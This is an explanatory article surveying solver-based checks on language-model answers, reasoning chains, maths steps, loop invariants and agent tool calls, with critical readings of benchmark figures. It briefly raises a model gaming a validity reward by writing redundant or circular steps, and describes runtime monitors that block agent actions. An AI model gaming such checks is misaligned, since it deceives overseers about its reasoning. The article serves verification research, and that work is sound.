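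ARc returns its findings without blocking anything, and the company's own software decides whether to send the answer, withhold it, ask the customer for more information or have the chatbot revise it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that AWS Greenlight, a related service that does block an agent's tool calls, became available in preview in December 2026. ARc takes 5 to 15 seconds on average to check an answer, largely because of the three translations. It also needs the complete answer before it can start, so customers can't read the reply as the chatbot writes it.

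### Can the visitor enter the park?

In the park example, all three models produce the same translation. The premises are that the visitor is a senior with $35.40 and that it is the low season. The conclusion is that the visitor may not enter. ARc's verdict is "satisfiable", which means the answer is consistent with the policy but doesn't follow from it. The two accompanying cases differ in whether the visitor buys credits.

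| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Senior discount | $15.00 (40%) | $9.375 (25%) |
| Processing fee | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Admission fee before tax | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part of the fee covered by credits | none | $15.00 |
| Part of the fee paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | none | $9.00 |
| Total spent before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
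| Total with 10% tax | **$35.75** | **$35.3375** |

Buying 15 credits loses the visitor $5.625 of discount but saves $6, because each dollar of credit costs only 60 cents. The difference is just enough to bring the total under $35.40. No other number of credits works, because five or ten don't save enough and twenty would cover more than half of the fee.

An and colleagues gave the same policy, question and answer to two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both wrongly judged the answer valid. Each calculated $35.75 correctly, then dismissed credits because a 25% discount is worse than a 40% discount, without calculating the total. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well get this right. But the mistake is natural, and a solver can't make it because it has to rule out every case before returning "valid".

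The example also shows that the verdict depends on the translation, even when the solver's reasoning is correct. The second total assumes that the tax applies to what the visitor actually spends, $32.125, which is the natural reading of "final expense". If the tax applied to the full admission fee of $38.125, the visitor would need about $35.94, and "no" would be valid.

"Satisfiable" is also an oddly mild verdict. The visitor asked whether $35.40 is enough, and in ordinary English the chatbot's "no" is wrong, because it is enough for anyone who knows about the credits. But a policy model without quantifiers can't directly express "there is some number of credits that gets this visitor in". It treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, like an unstated age. ARc therefore wouldn't accept a plain "yes" either, since a visitor who buys no credits can't enter. To pass,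 the answer would have to mention the credits. This is useful if the aim is to give customers complete answers, but ARc then fails to accept some answers that most people would call correct.

### How often ARc is right

The main test used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about long documents in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. An and colleagues took 391 items from 59 documents, using 377 answers as valid examples and 14 unanswerable questions as examples that ARc should not accept. They then created 172 more bad answers by mechanically editing good ones. For example, if the original answer was "Yes, if you bought the ticket in the last 30 days", deleting the condition makes it incomplete, and changing "yes" to "no" makes it false. Other edits merged contradictory answers into one.

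This produced 563 items. An and colleagues ran each one three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, because language models don't always give the same output. ARc built the policy models automatically, and nobody corrected them. The test counted every verdict other than "valid" as a failure to accept, so it doesn't show how well ARc tells the other six verdicts apart.

| Verifier | Good answers accepted (of 1,131) | Bad answers accepted (of 558) | Recall | False-acceptance rate | Precision | "Soundness" |
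|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 16.9% | 2.5% | 93.2% | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 32.4% | 5.4% | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 97.1% |
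| LINC | 75 | 1 | 6.6% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

An and colleagues set a target of 99% "soundness" and compare recall among the verifiers that reach it. Only ARc and LINC do, and ARc has the higher recall. LINC made fewer false acceptances but failed to produce usable formulas for 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with five for ARc.

An and colleagues use "soundness" for a measured rate, not for the logical guarantee described in the first section:

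"soundness" = 1 − (false acceptances ÷ all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A verifier can get a high score by rejecting nearly everything, just as it can get a low false-acceptance rate that way. The denominator includes every decision, and two thirds of the answers were good, so even a verifier that accepted everything would score 67%. ARc accepted 179 answers and scored 99.4%. A verifier that accepted 179 answers at random would accept about 59 bad ones and still score 96.5%.

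An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the false-acceptance rate, rewards abstention, so they report recall beside it. They use it because a company whose chatbot handles thousands of conversations a day reasonably wants to know how likely any one of them is to end in a wrong approval. But a customer or an employee who sees an answer marked "valid" wants to know how likely that answer is to be right, which precision measures. Ten of ARc's 179 acceptances (5.6%) were wrong, compared with 30 of 396 (7.6%) for the three judges. ARc is still ahead, but by much less than the false-acceptance rates suggest.

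Precision would be higher for a chatbot that is usually right. If 950 of 1,000 answers were correct and ARc kept the same recall and false-acceptance rate, it would accept about 142 good answers and one bad one. It would also fail to accept about 808 good answers, which the company would have to revise, send to staff or use unchecked. An and colleagues regard this as an acceptable tradeoff in regulated industries, where a wrong promise can do far more harm than a delay. Whether the tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the company does with the other 857 answers. If staff review all of them, ARc has removed about a seventh of their work.

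AWS's advertising gives a different impression. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" without explaining how AWS measured it, and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. In the test above, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses. Its overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%, whereas a verifier that accepted every response would have scored 67%.

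Requiring three translations to agree, rather than using one, prevented 17 false acceptances by ARc but lost 148 correct ones, or about nine for each mistake avoided. Most of the missing recall has other causes, though, because even with a single translation ARc accepted only 28% of the good answers. The judges' recall wasn't much higher, perhaps partly because their instructions used the same strict definition of "valid", under which an answer that omits a necessary condition fails. More lenient methods accepted far more answers. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies among several sampled answers, accepted 86.3% of the good ones and 21.1% of the bad ones.

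The solver's own contribution is less clear. With a single translation, ARc performed almost the same as the three judges. In another experiment, on slightly fewer decisions, An and colleagues gave the judges ARc's formal rules instead of the original document. The judges' false-acceptance rate fell from 5.0% to 3.5%, and their recall fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. So language models that read the rules, without a solver, were about as selective as ARc with one translation. This suggests that much of ARc's caution in this test comes from the policy model and the requirement for agreement. Unlike the judges, the solver gives a list of the rules behind each verdict, which another program can check.

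The figures also may not carry over to a real chatbot. Edits such as deleting a condition or reversing an answer produce clean logical errors. A chatbot may instead misread an exception or mention a fee that doesn't exist, and An and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may not represent such errors well. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the edited dataset isn't public. The false-acceptance rate rests on 186 bad answers, since running each item three times doesn't create more independent items.

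### What human review adds

Since ARc's main advantage over LINC is that people can correct the rules in advance, a test with uncorrected rules may understate what ARc can do. An and colleagues examined this in a small study of Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test cases, they compared ARc's first policy model with one that people had revised. Some cases were sentences copied from the policy, a language model wrote others, and three people wrote the rest. People decided the correct verdict for each.

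| | Good answers accepted (of 44) | Bad answers accepted (of 18) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 11 | 2 | 25.0% | 84.6% |
| After review | 20 | 0 | 45.5% | 100% |

One of the errors that the reviewers found shows how the verdicts help. A customer says that the flight operated but that the airline denied them boarding, and the chatbot answers that they can have a refund. The answer is correct, but ARc returned "impossible", together with two rules:

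- if the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund
- if the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund

Both rules apply to this customer, and they contradict each other. The policy itself is reasonable. It begins with a general statement that passengers who miss a flight get nothing, and lists the exceptions much later. ARc translates the document in separate spans, so it turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. An and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. A reviewer can correct it by adding the exceptions to the first rule.

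Other problems were in the policy's own wording, so no translator could have solved them. The policy offers a refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. It also leaves open what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Someone at the airline has to decide what the rule is in these cases. Finding such gaps is useful even to a company that never deploys the verifier.

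The revision took several person-hours for one policy. That is little work if the company then uses the policy model to check thousands of answers, but a longer document would take more, and the company would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever the policy changed.

The improvement is encouraging, but the study is too small to show much about false acceptances. Finding none among 18 bad answers is compatible with a true rate of about 15%. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new to the finished policy model. Even after the review, ARc accepted fewer than half of the good answers.

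### Using the rules without the solver

A company can also use the formal rules earlier, while the answer is being generated. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026), in *VERAFI*, did this for questions about companies' financial reports. They used ARc to produce more than 80 rules, such as the definition of return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. They placed rules in the prompt of a language-model agent and told it to check its calculations against them. No solver examined the agent's answers, so the rules are only instructions that the agent may misapply or ignore, although VERAFI's full name begins with "Verified". *interwhen (2026)* keeps the separate check and has a language model turn a policy into verifier code, with a proof in Lean that the code matches a formal specification.

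A language-model judge rated 52.4% of VERAFI's answers factually correct when the system only retrieved relevant passages and wrote an answer from them. This rose to 90.4% when an agent could also use a calculator, run Python code and search the web, and to 94.7% when its prompt also included the rules. Most of the gain came from the tools. The test appears to have had only about 21 questions, since the share of questions for which each retrieval method found a relevant passage is always a multiple of 1/21. If so, the rules changed the result for roughly one question, and the last 4.3 percentage points may mean very little.

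## Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

ARc compares a chatbot's conclusion with a policy, regardless of the reasoning behind it. That isn't always enough, because a right answer can follow from a wrong step. Suppose a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie, born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob, and someone asks a language model whether he qualified in 2023. The model answers that Charlie was at most 15, so he was under 21 and qualified. He did qualify, but he was 17 or 18. The error doesn't change the answer because his real age is also under 21. If the benefit ended at 16, the same reasoning would give the wrong answer.

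A chain with a wrong step can still reach the right answer, either because the conclusion didn't depend on that step or because another error cancelled it out. If the only possible answers are yes and no, a guess is right half the time. Anyone who plans to reuse the reasoning in another case needs to know about any wrong steps.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, use Charlie's case to introduce a verifier called VeriCoT, which checks every step of a written chain of thought. (Whether those are the steps the model relied on is a separate question, which Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, in *NSF-CoT*, try to answer.)

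### How VeriCoT works

VeriCoT keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at the start. It then takes the steps of the chain in order and does the following with each:

1. **Translation.** A language model translates the step into a formula for the SMT solver Z3. It reuses the terms from earlier steps and adds new ones if it has to. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT labels the step "untranslatable".
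2. **Contradiction test.** If the established statements entail that the step is false, VeriCoT labels it a "contradiction".
3. **Entailment test.** If the established statements entail the step, VeriCoT accepts it and adds it to the list.
4. **Search for premises.** If the step is still open, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates them and discards any that conflict with the list. If the rest are enough to entail the step, it adds them and the step to the list. If not, it labels the step "ungrounded".

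The chain passes only if every step passes. VeriCoT adds even an ungrounded step to the list that later steps can build on, so that those steps don't all fail for the same reason.

With "at most 18" in place of "at most 15", Charlie's chain passes:

| Step | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source of the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | The question |
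| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year | Common sense |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies | The document |
| Charlie qualifies | None needed | |

The third step is narrower than the rule in the document but follows from it, since everyone who is 18 or younger is under 21.

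Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that if the second step had been "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would have found that it contradicts the premise about birth years. The premise sets only an upper limit on Charlie's age, 2023 − 2005 = 18, so it neither entails the step nor contradicts it. Charlie could be 17, which would make the step false, or 10, which would make it true. A contradiction would require a lower limit as well, such as "a person's age is at least the current year minus their birth year, minus one", which would mean Charlie has to be 17 or 18.

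VeriCoT would therefore treat "at most 15" as an open step and look for premises to support it. It would probably find none and label the step "ungrounded", so the chain would still fail. The reason for the failure matters because the solver can establish a contradiction by itself, whereas the result for an open step depends on which premises a language model proposes. A counterexample, such as an age of 17, would also be more informative than the label, and *SymDiag* (2026) describes a step checker that can return one.

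The contradiction test is also limited to the statements collected so far. In a puzzle about animals, one chain includes a passing claim that the only animal that eats another is the mouse, which eats the tiger. This is false because the rabbit eats the dog in the puzzle. VeriCoT labelled the claim "ungrounded" because the statement about the rabbit was not yet on its list.

### Unstated premises

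Language models, like people, leave a great deal unsaid when they reason. Feng and colleagues found that letting VeriCoT add unstated premises raised the share of chains that passed from 3.3% to 45.2% on ProofWriter (small sets of invented facts and rules), from 2.9% to 25.3% on BioASQ (biomedical questions about research abstracts), and from 0.6% to 15.2% on SARA (US tax law).

A premise generator may make a step valid by simply assuming it. If a step doesn't contradict the established statements, then a premise identical to the step doesn't contradict them either, and it trivially entails the step. Logical checks alone would therefore let the generator validate every open step. In practice, the language model doesn't always supply such premises, since "ungrounded" was the most common reason for failure.

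VeriCoT can pass a step by adding a premise that only restates it. In one SARA question, the task is to decide whether section 3306(c)(1) of the tax code applies to a farm worker called Bob. One step in the chain is that the section covers all agricultural labour. To support this step, VeriCoT added the "commonsense" premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. The premise and the step have the same formula, so the step passed. The real provision makes exceptions for large farm employers, so the premise is false as well as circular.

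A circular premise is sometimes acceptable. The first premise in Charlie's chain also repeats the step, but it comes from the question, where anyone can check it, whereas a premise based on common sense has no such text to check it against.

VeriCoT can have a language-model judge review the premises. For a premise from the document, the judge decides whether the document supports it. For a commonsense premise, it decides whether the premise is acceptable given the context and the step. The results were:

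| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document premises that the judge found supported | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| Commonsense premises that the judge found acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

The judge offers some protection against absurd premises, such as Feng and colleagues' example "the sky is purple". But these figures are one language model's ratings of another's work, and errors accumulate over a chain. If 93.5% of document premises are sound and errors are independent, a chain that needs five of them has all five right only 71% of the time. The judge is also ill-suited to catching circular reasoning, because a premise that repeats a plausible step is itself plausible. Feng and colleagues separately assessed whether each commonsense premise was necessary for its step, but a premise that repeats the step would also do well on that test.

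*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) imposes stricter rules. For each step, the model must list the given facts and earlier conclusions it uses, the unstated commonsense assumptions it relies on, and the new conclusion. The system then checks that no premise comes from the statement the model is trying to decide, that the assumptions are acceptable, and that all the premises can be true together. The first check prevents the model from assuming the final answer, but whether it can assume an intermediate step still depends on the judge.

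### Passing chains and right answers

The main test of VeriCoT used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth column of the table below follows from the others.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among chains that passed ("precision") | Right answers among chains that failed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (400 questions) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.8% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (340 questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
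| SARA (367 questions) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% | 80.0% |

"Precision" here means the share of passing chains with a correct final answer, whether or not every step is valid. A passing chain that reaches the correct answer despite a wrong step counts as a success. The figure therefore can't show how often VeriCoT accepts a bad step, which is the error it is supposed to prevent.

Feng and colleagues call a pass "a strong predictor of final answer correctness", which is true on ProofWriter, where the puzzle states all the rules in short, simple sentences, but not clearly true on BioASQ or SARA. On BioASQ, a chain that passed was hardly more likely to have the right answer than one that failed. The gap is about three answers among the 86 chains that passed on BioASQ and about five among 56 on SARA, and chance could easily explain either.

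Most of the correct answers on BioASQ and SARA came with chains that failed VeriCoT's check. Some of those chains may have been flawed, and VeriCoT may have wrongly rejected others. Separating the two cases requires steps that people have labelled by hand, because the final answers aren't enough. *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (2025) provides a dataset of such steps. It reports that language models detected unsound steps in the dataset fairly well and that symbolic methods did worse. The paper still argues for transparent methods, because a reader can inspect how they reached a verdict.

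### Self-correction and training

VeriCoT's labels can also serve as feedback. When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the model the formulas, the premises and the errors, and told it to revise its reasoning.

| Dataset | Chains that passed, before and after | Right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% → 60.1% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% → 33.4% | 81.4% → 82.0% |
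| SARA | 15.2% → 25.2% | 80.0% → 81.4% |

After revision, many more chains passed, but the answers hardly changed. Adding the judge's opinions to the feedback made no consistent difference. On ProofWriter, about 78% of the chains that passed only after revision had the right answer, compared with 94% of those that passed at the first attempt. So a pass after revision seems to be weaker evidence that the answer is right.

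Some of the revisions were real improvements. In the animal puzzle, the model dropped the false claim about eating, which was unnecessary. In the case of Bob the farm worker, it dropped a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT couldn't translate because it expressed only a possibility.

Another revision passed without removing the problem. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, are suitable for delivering drugs, and the correct answer was yes. The first chain stated that these pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and then concluded that they admit a type of drug molecule heavier than that. VeriCoT correctly reported a contradiction. The revised chain argued from one particular pore, Cx43, and passed. But its formulas include the following four statements:

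- Cx43 pores are connexin hemichannels.
- Connexin hemichannels admit nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons.
- Cx43 pores admit every macromolecule.
- Every macromolecule is heavier than 1,000 daltons.

If at least one Cx43 pore exists, these statements can all be true only if there are no macromolecules. None of the formulas requires macromolecules to exist, so the solver finds no contradiction. A biologist reading the four lines would still notice at once that the two claims about size conflict.

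Feng and colleagues also used VeriCoT to select training data for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on about 1,200 chains written by Claude, selected either at random or because they had passed VeriCoT's checks. Choosing chains that had passed raised the model's accuracy from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ and from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter. Each dataset had only a few hundred test questions, so these gains could be due to chance. The method is still attractive because it can select training data without correct answers.

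They then trained the model on about 900 pairs of chains, each with one that passed and one that failed, to make it favour chains that pass. The share of its chains that passed rose by about four percentage points on each dataset, and its accuracy barely changed. The conference version of *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) adds a reinforcement-learning experiment. Rewarding the model for passing VeriCoT's checks as well as for correct answers gave accuracy one to one and a half points higher than rewarding correct answers alone. The training lasted only four steps, so this is a very early result.

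A model rewarded for valid steps might learn to write valid but useless ones, because a step that repeats a premise always follows from it. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) addresses this by using a solver to distinguish steps that make progress from redundant ones.

VeriCoT checks a chain only after it is complete. Hu and colleagues object that by then a wrong step may have corrupted later steps, and a user may already have acted on the answer. *VeryTrace* is motivated by the same concern about early errors and makes the dependencies between steps explicit. LogicTrack instead checks each step as the model writes it. It scores the step by combining the checks on its premises with the solver's verdict, and makes the model rewrite the step if the score is too low. A step that the solver neither proves nor refutes gets partial credit. "Charlie is at most 15" would be such a step, so the operator's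 threshold would determine whether the model had to rewrite it.

On ProofWriter, LogicTrack raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54.3% to 79.9%, but four of the seven models tested became slightly less accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed verification fell from 46.3% to 16.1%. Its accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.6%, so more verifiable reasoning evidently does not always produce more accurate answers.

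### Checking mathematical steps in Lean

Mathematics relies less on common sense, and its steps are easier to state exactly. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, check them with the proof assistant Lean. Their system, also called Safe, has GPT-4o write a Lean theorem for each step which, if true, shows that the step is correct. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, then makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem, and Lean checks each attempt. Every step ends in one of four states:

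- It needs no verification (for example, it only restates the problem).
- Safe failed to produce a usable theorem.
- Safe produced a theorem and proved it.
- Safe produced a theorem but failed to prove it.

Lean can express claims that a calculation can't settle. In one problem, a step is the claim that an expression is zero if and only if *x* = −4. A program could test many values of *x*, but a proof covers every value.

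Much still depends on the translation, as another example shows. A shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step claims that it originally cost $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price and proves that the original price is $36. But GPT-4o supplied the 0.4, and the proof can't show that this premise is right. If GPT-4o had misread "60% off" and written 0.6, Lean would have proved that the shirt originally cost $24.

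Liu and colleagues tested Safe on 43,652 reasoning steps. It translated about 71% of them into valid Lean theorems and proved 81.2% of those theorems. GPT-4o-mini rated 80.9% of the theorems as good matches for their steps and 18.6% as poor matches. A poor match can hide an error, for instance if the translator corrects a wrong step while translating it.

A failed proof is weak evidence of a mistake, since the theorem may misstate the step or the prover may have run out of attempts. When Safe proved a step, the solution containing it reached the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% when the proof failed. A stronger prover would make failures more informative, but it would not correct theorems that misstate the step.

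For this reason, Safe doesn't reject a solution over one unproved step. A very small neural network converts the sequence of states into a score between 0 and 1. Safe uses weighted multiplication to combine this score with one from a process reward model, a language model trained to score steps, so a very low score from either pulls down the combined score. It scores five solutions to the same problem this way and returns the one with the highest combined score.

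The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The third column uses the best trained scorer that Liu and colleagues tested, and the fourth uses the best pair of trained scorers they tested.

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Best of five, one trained scorer | Best of five, two trained scorers | Best of five, Lean states only | Best of five, Safe | At least one of five correct |
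|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 34.7 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 36.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 62.6 |

The Lean states do strikingly well alone, given that the small network receives only a list such as "proved, proved, failed, proved", without the problem or the solution. But Safe's lead over a pair of trained scorers is small except with DeepSeek-Math. With Llama 3.1, it is two problems out of 500. Safe also needs roughly four to eight times as many language-model calls per step as a process reward model.

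The Lean proofs give a reader something to inspect, which a trained scorer doesn't. However, they don't guarantee that Safe chooses a correct answer, because its choice depends on two learned scores.

### LORIS and the final check

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool that helps a language model prove that a program is correct. Its step checker is only advisory, and the result is accepted only if it passes Frama-C, a conventional program verifier.

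The task is to find loop invariants. A loop repeats a piece of code, and an invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. A proof by invariant shows that the invariant is true at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that, when the loop ends, it implies the property the programmer wants.

In one example, a number *a* starts at 0, and a counter *j* runs from 1 to *m*. Each pass adds 1 to *a* or subtracts 1 from it. The programmer wants to prove that *a* ends up between −*m* and *m*. GPT-4o proposed a good invariant, that *a* is always between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, but Frama-C could not complete the third part of the proof. LORIS then took these steps:

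1. It told the model to write out, in English, why the property follows when the loop ends. The model wrote that *j* is then greater than *m*, so *j* = *m* + 1.
2. A language model translated this step into the implication "if *j* > *m*, then *j* = *m* + 1".
3. An SMT solver found the implication invalid, since *j* could be *m* + 2.
4. LORIS told the model exactly which inference had failed and why.

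The model then added the missing invariant, *j* ≤ *m* + 1, and Frama-C accepted the proof. When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it proposed "*a* is between −*m* and *m*". That invariant fails because another pass can raise *a* to *m* + 1 if *a* is already *m*.

LORIS also checks whether the "if" part of each implication follows from what the model has already stated. If it doesn't, LORIS reports an error, whereas VeriCoT would look for a premise to fill the gap. This strictness is reasonable in a proof about numbers in a short program, because such a proof should not need unstated common sense.

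With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. Two earlier tools, which give the model counterexamples instead of checking its reasoning, succeeded in about 85% of runs. In 41% of LORIS's successful runs, the model's first proposal failed and it succeeded after receiving feedback. Some of those runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without feedback, so the figure probably overstates what the feedback contributed. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, one of the earlier tools had a slightly higher success rate than LORIS (82.6% against 81.9%).

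LORIS is better at repairing a faulty step than a faulty plan. It failed to verify one program whose proof depended on the fact that a branch of the code could never run. The model's argument was wrong from the start because it treated that branch as reachable, and the feedback led the model to keep repairing the argument's details.

Li and colleagues examined 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 of them (83.3%) correct, about the same share that GPT-4o-mini rated as good in Safe. A typical error was to translate the instruction "increase *x* by 1" as the equation *x* = *x* + 1, which no number satisfies. In LORIS, a bad translation can't cause a false acceptance, because Frama-C checks the proposed invariants against the program itself and never uses the translated steps. A bad translation may still lead to misleading advice for the model or hide a real mistake, and either can waste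 time or leave a program unsolved.

The protection depends on Frama-C working correctly and on the programmer having written down the right property. It is possible only because the program and the property were already formal. Charlie's benefits and Bob's taxes have no formal original to check a translation against, so an error in translating a step can make the verdict wrong.

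## Checking plans and actions before they are carried out

A benefits office can send a correction if its chatbot gives someone a wrong answer, but it may not be able to recover money that an agent has paid to the wrong person. Agents that can do such damage need a runtime monitor, a verifier that can stop an action before it takes effect.

The monitor sits between the agent and its tools. Each time the agent proposes an action, such as a call to the payment system, the monitor does three things:

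1. It updates its record of the situation from the results of earlier actions.
2. It checks the proposed action against the rule, given that record.
3. It allows the action, blocks it, or sends it back with an explanation so that the agent can repair it.

Many rules depend on what has already happened, so a monitor needs a record of past events, but this record can be very short. To enforce "verify the customer's identity before any refund", the monitor only needs to store whether a verification has succeeded.

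### The refund rule as a formula and a machine

Temporal logic adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. In it, the refund rule is

(not *refund*) W *verified*

The W stands for "weak until". The formula is true if no refund happens before a verification succeeds, and also if neither ever happens. Ordinary "until" would require a verification in every conversation, so an agent that only told a customer the opening hours would break the rule. The weak version is a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation as soon as it occurs.

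A machine with two states, Unverified and Verified, enforces the formula. It starts in Unverified.

| Current state | A verification succeeds | The agent proposes a refund | The agent proposes anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Move to Verified | Block | Allow |
| Verified | Stay in Verified | Allow | Allow |

The two runs below contain the same three actions in different orders.

| Step | Compliant run | State before the step | Verdict | Violating run | State before the step | Verdict |
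|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Unverified | Allow | Look up the order | Unverified | Allow |
| 2 | Verify identity (succeeds) | Unverified | Allow | Refund $40 | Unverified | **Block** |
| 3 | Refund $40 | Verified | Allow | Verify identity (succeeds) | Unverified | Allow |

After step 3 of the violating run, the machine is in the Verified state, so the agent can propose the refund again and it will be allowed. Without a monitor, both runs would end with a verified customer and a $40 refund, so a check of the final account would find no difference.

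Even a state machine this small is easy to get wrong. It has to change state when the identity check succeeds. If it changed when the agent requested the check, it would allow the refund even if the check failed. Each customer also needs a separate copy of the machine, because otherwise an agent could verify Ana and then refund Ben.

### RvLLM

The refund monitor gets its facts from tool results, which have a fixed format, but many rules depend on facts that appear only in ordinary prose. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such cases, RvLLM, in which experts write the rules and a language model extracts the facts from the text.

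The experts write in a small specification language called ESL. Every rule has an "if" part and a "then" part, and applies to all people or things. Singapore's ban on chewing gum on railway premises becomes

InRailway(*x*) ⇒ not ChewGum(*x*)

The expert also describes each predicate (here InRailway and ChewGum) in plain English, and the language model uses these descriptions to determine what to look for. ESL has no temporal operators, so an expert stating the refund rule would have to put the order of events into a predicate, such as "*x* passed an identity check before the refund".

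RvLLM then works in four stages:

1. **Interpretation.** A language model lists the people and things in the text and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown for each of them. In one story, Alex chews gum on a crowded train and it flies onto a stranger's shirt. Both people are on the railway, Alex is chewing gum, and for the stranger that is unknown.
2. **Normalisation.** RvLLM rewrites the rules so that each has a list of conditions and a single conclusion. For example, "if *a* and *b*, then *c* or *d*" becomes "if *a*, *b* and not *c*, then *d*" and "if *a*, *b* and not *d*, then *c*".
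3. **Forward chaining.** RvLLM applies every rule whose conditions are all true, adds the conclusions to its facts, and repeats. It stops when it has nothing to add or when a statement is both true and false. The rule implies that Alex is not chewing gum, which conflicts with the story, so RvLLM reports a violation.
4. **Follow-up question.** If the chaining produces a new statement and no conflict, RvLLM asks the model under test whether that statement is true. If the model disagrees, RvLLM reports an inconsistency.

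The last stage is useful when, for example, a model wrongly answers that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. The specification contains the rule that if *x* > *y* and *z* > 0, then *xz* > *yz*. Taking *z* as 10, RvLLM infers that 151.2 is greater than 152 and asks the model whether this is true. RvLLM detects a contradiction if the model answers "no", but misses the error if the model repeats its mistake and answers "yes".

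Forward chaining is quick, but it misses some conclusions that an SMT solver would find. Given "if *a*, then *c*" and "if not *a*, then *c*", *c* must be true whether or not *a* is. Forward chaining can't apply either rule until *a* or "not *a*" has been established.

Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM on three tasks. For the railway rules, a research scientist spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations. The test had 304 short scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. A violation counted as detected if either the model alone or RvLLM found it. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 37.0% of violations alone and 87.2% with RvLLM, while DeepSeek-V3 went from 78.3% to 94.0%. This scoring favors RvLLM somewhat, because adding a second detector can't lower the detection rate, though it can add false alarms, as it did for six of the 13 models. Still, RvLLM used the same model that was tested alone,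 so Gemini evidently identified many facts when asked about them separately that it missed when judging the whole scenario.

In the second task, each model made 100 comparisons of decimals. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, never produced a usable interpretation. Across the other 12 models, RvLLM flagged 118 wrong answers, missed four, and raised 14 false alarms. Ordinary code would compare the numbers perfectly, so these results are mainly evidence that the inference procedure works when the facts are easy to read.

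The third task was harder. Twelve models produced 144 wrong solutions to inequalities from school-leaving exams, and RvLLM checked them against rules about factorisation, intervals and endpoints. With the same rules and chaining, it detected 45 of the 144 when DeepSeek-V3 read the solutions and 23 when Qwen 2.5 32B did. The rules covered only 61 of the wrong solutions, so RvLLM would have missed the other 83 even with a model that read every solution perfectly.

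### interwhen

Writing rules by hand takes expert time. *interwhen* instead generates them from a written policy and checks an agent's tool calls against them. Before the agent starts work, a language model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiments) splits the policy into rules, writes a verifier for each, and lists the tool calls each verifier must check. For example, the verifier for a rule on refund destinations runs before any call that cancels an order.

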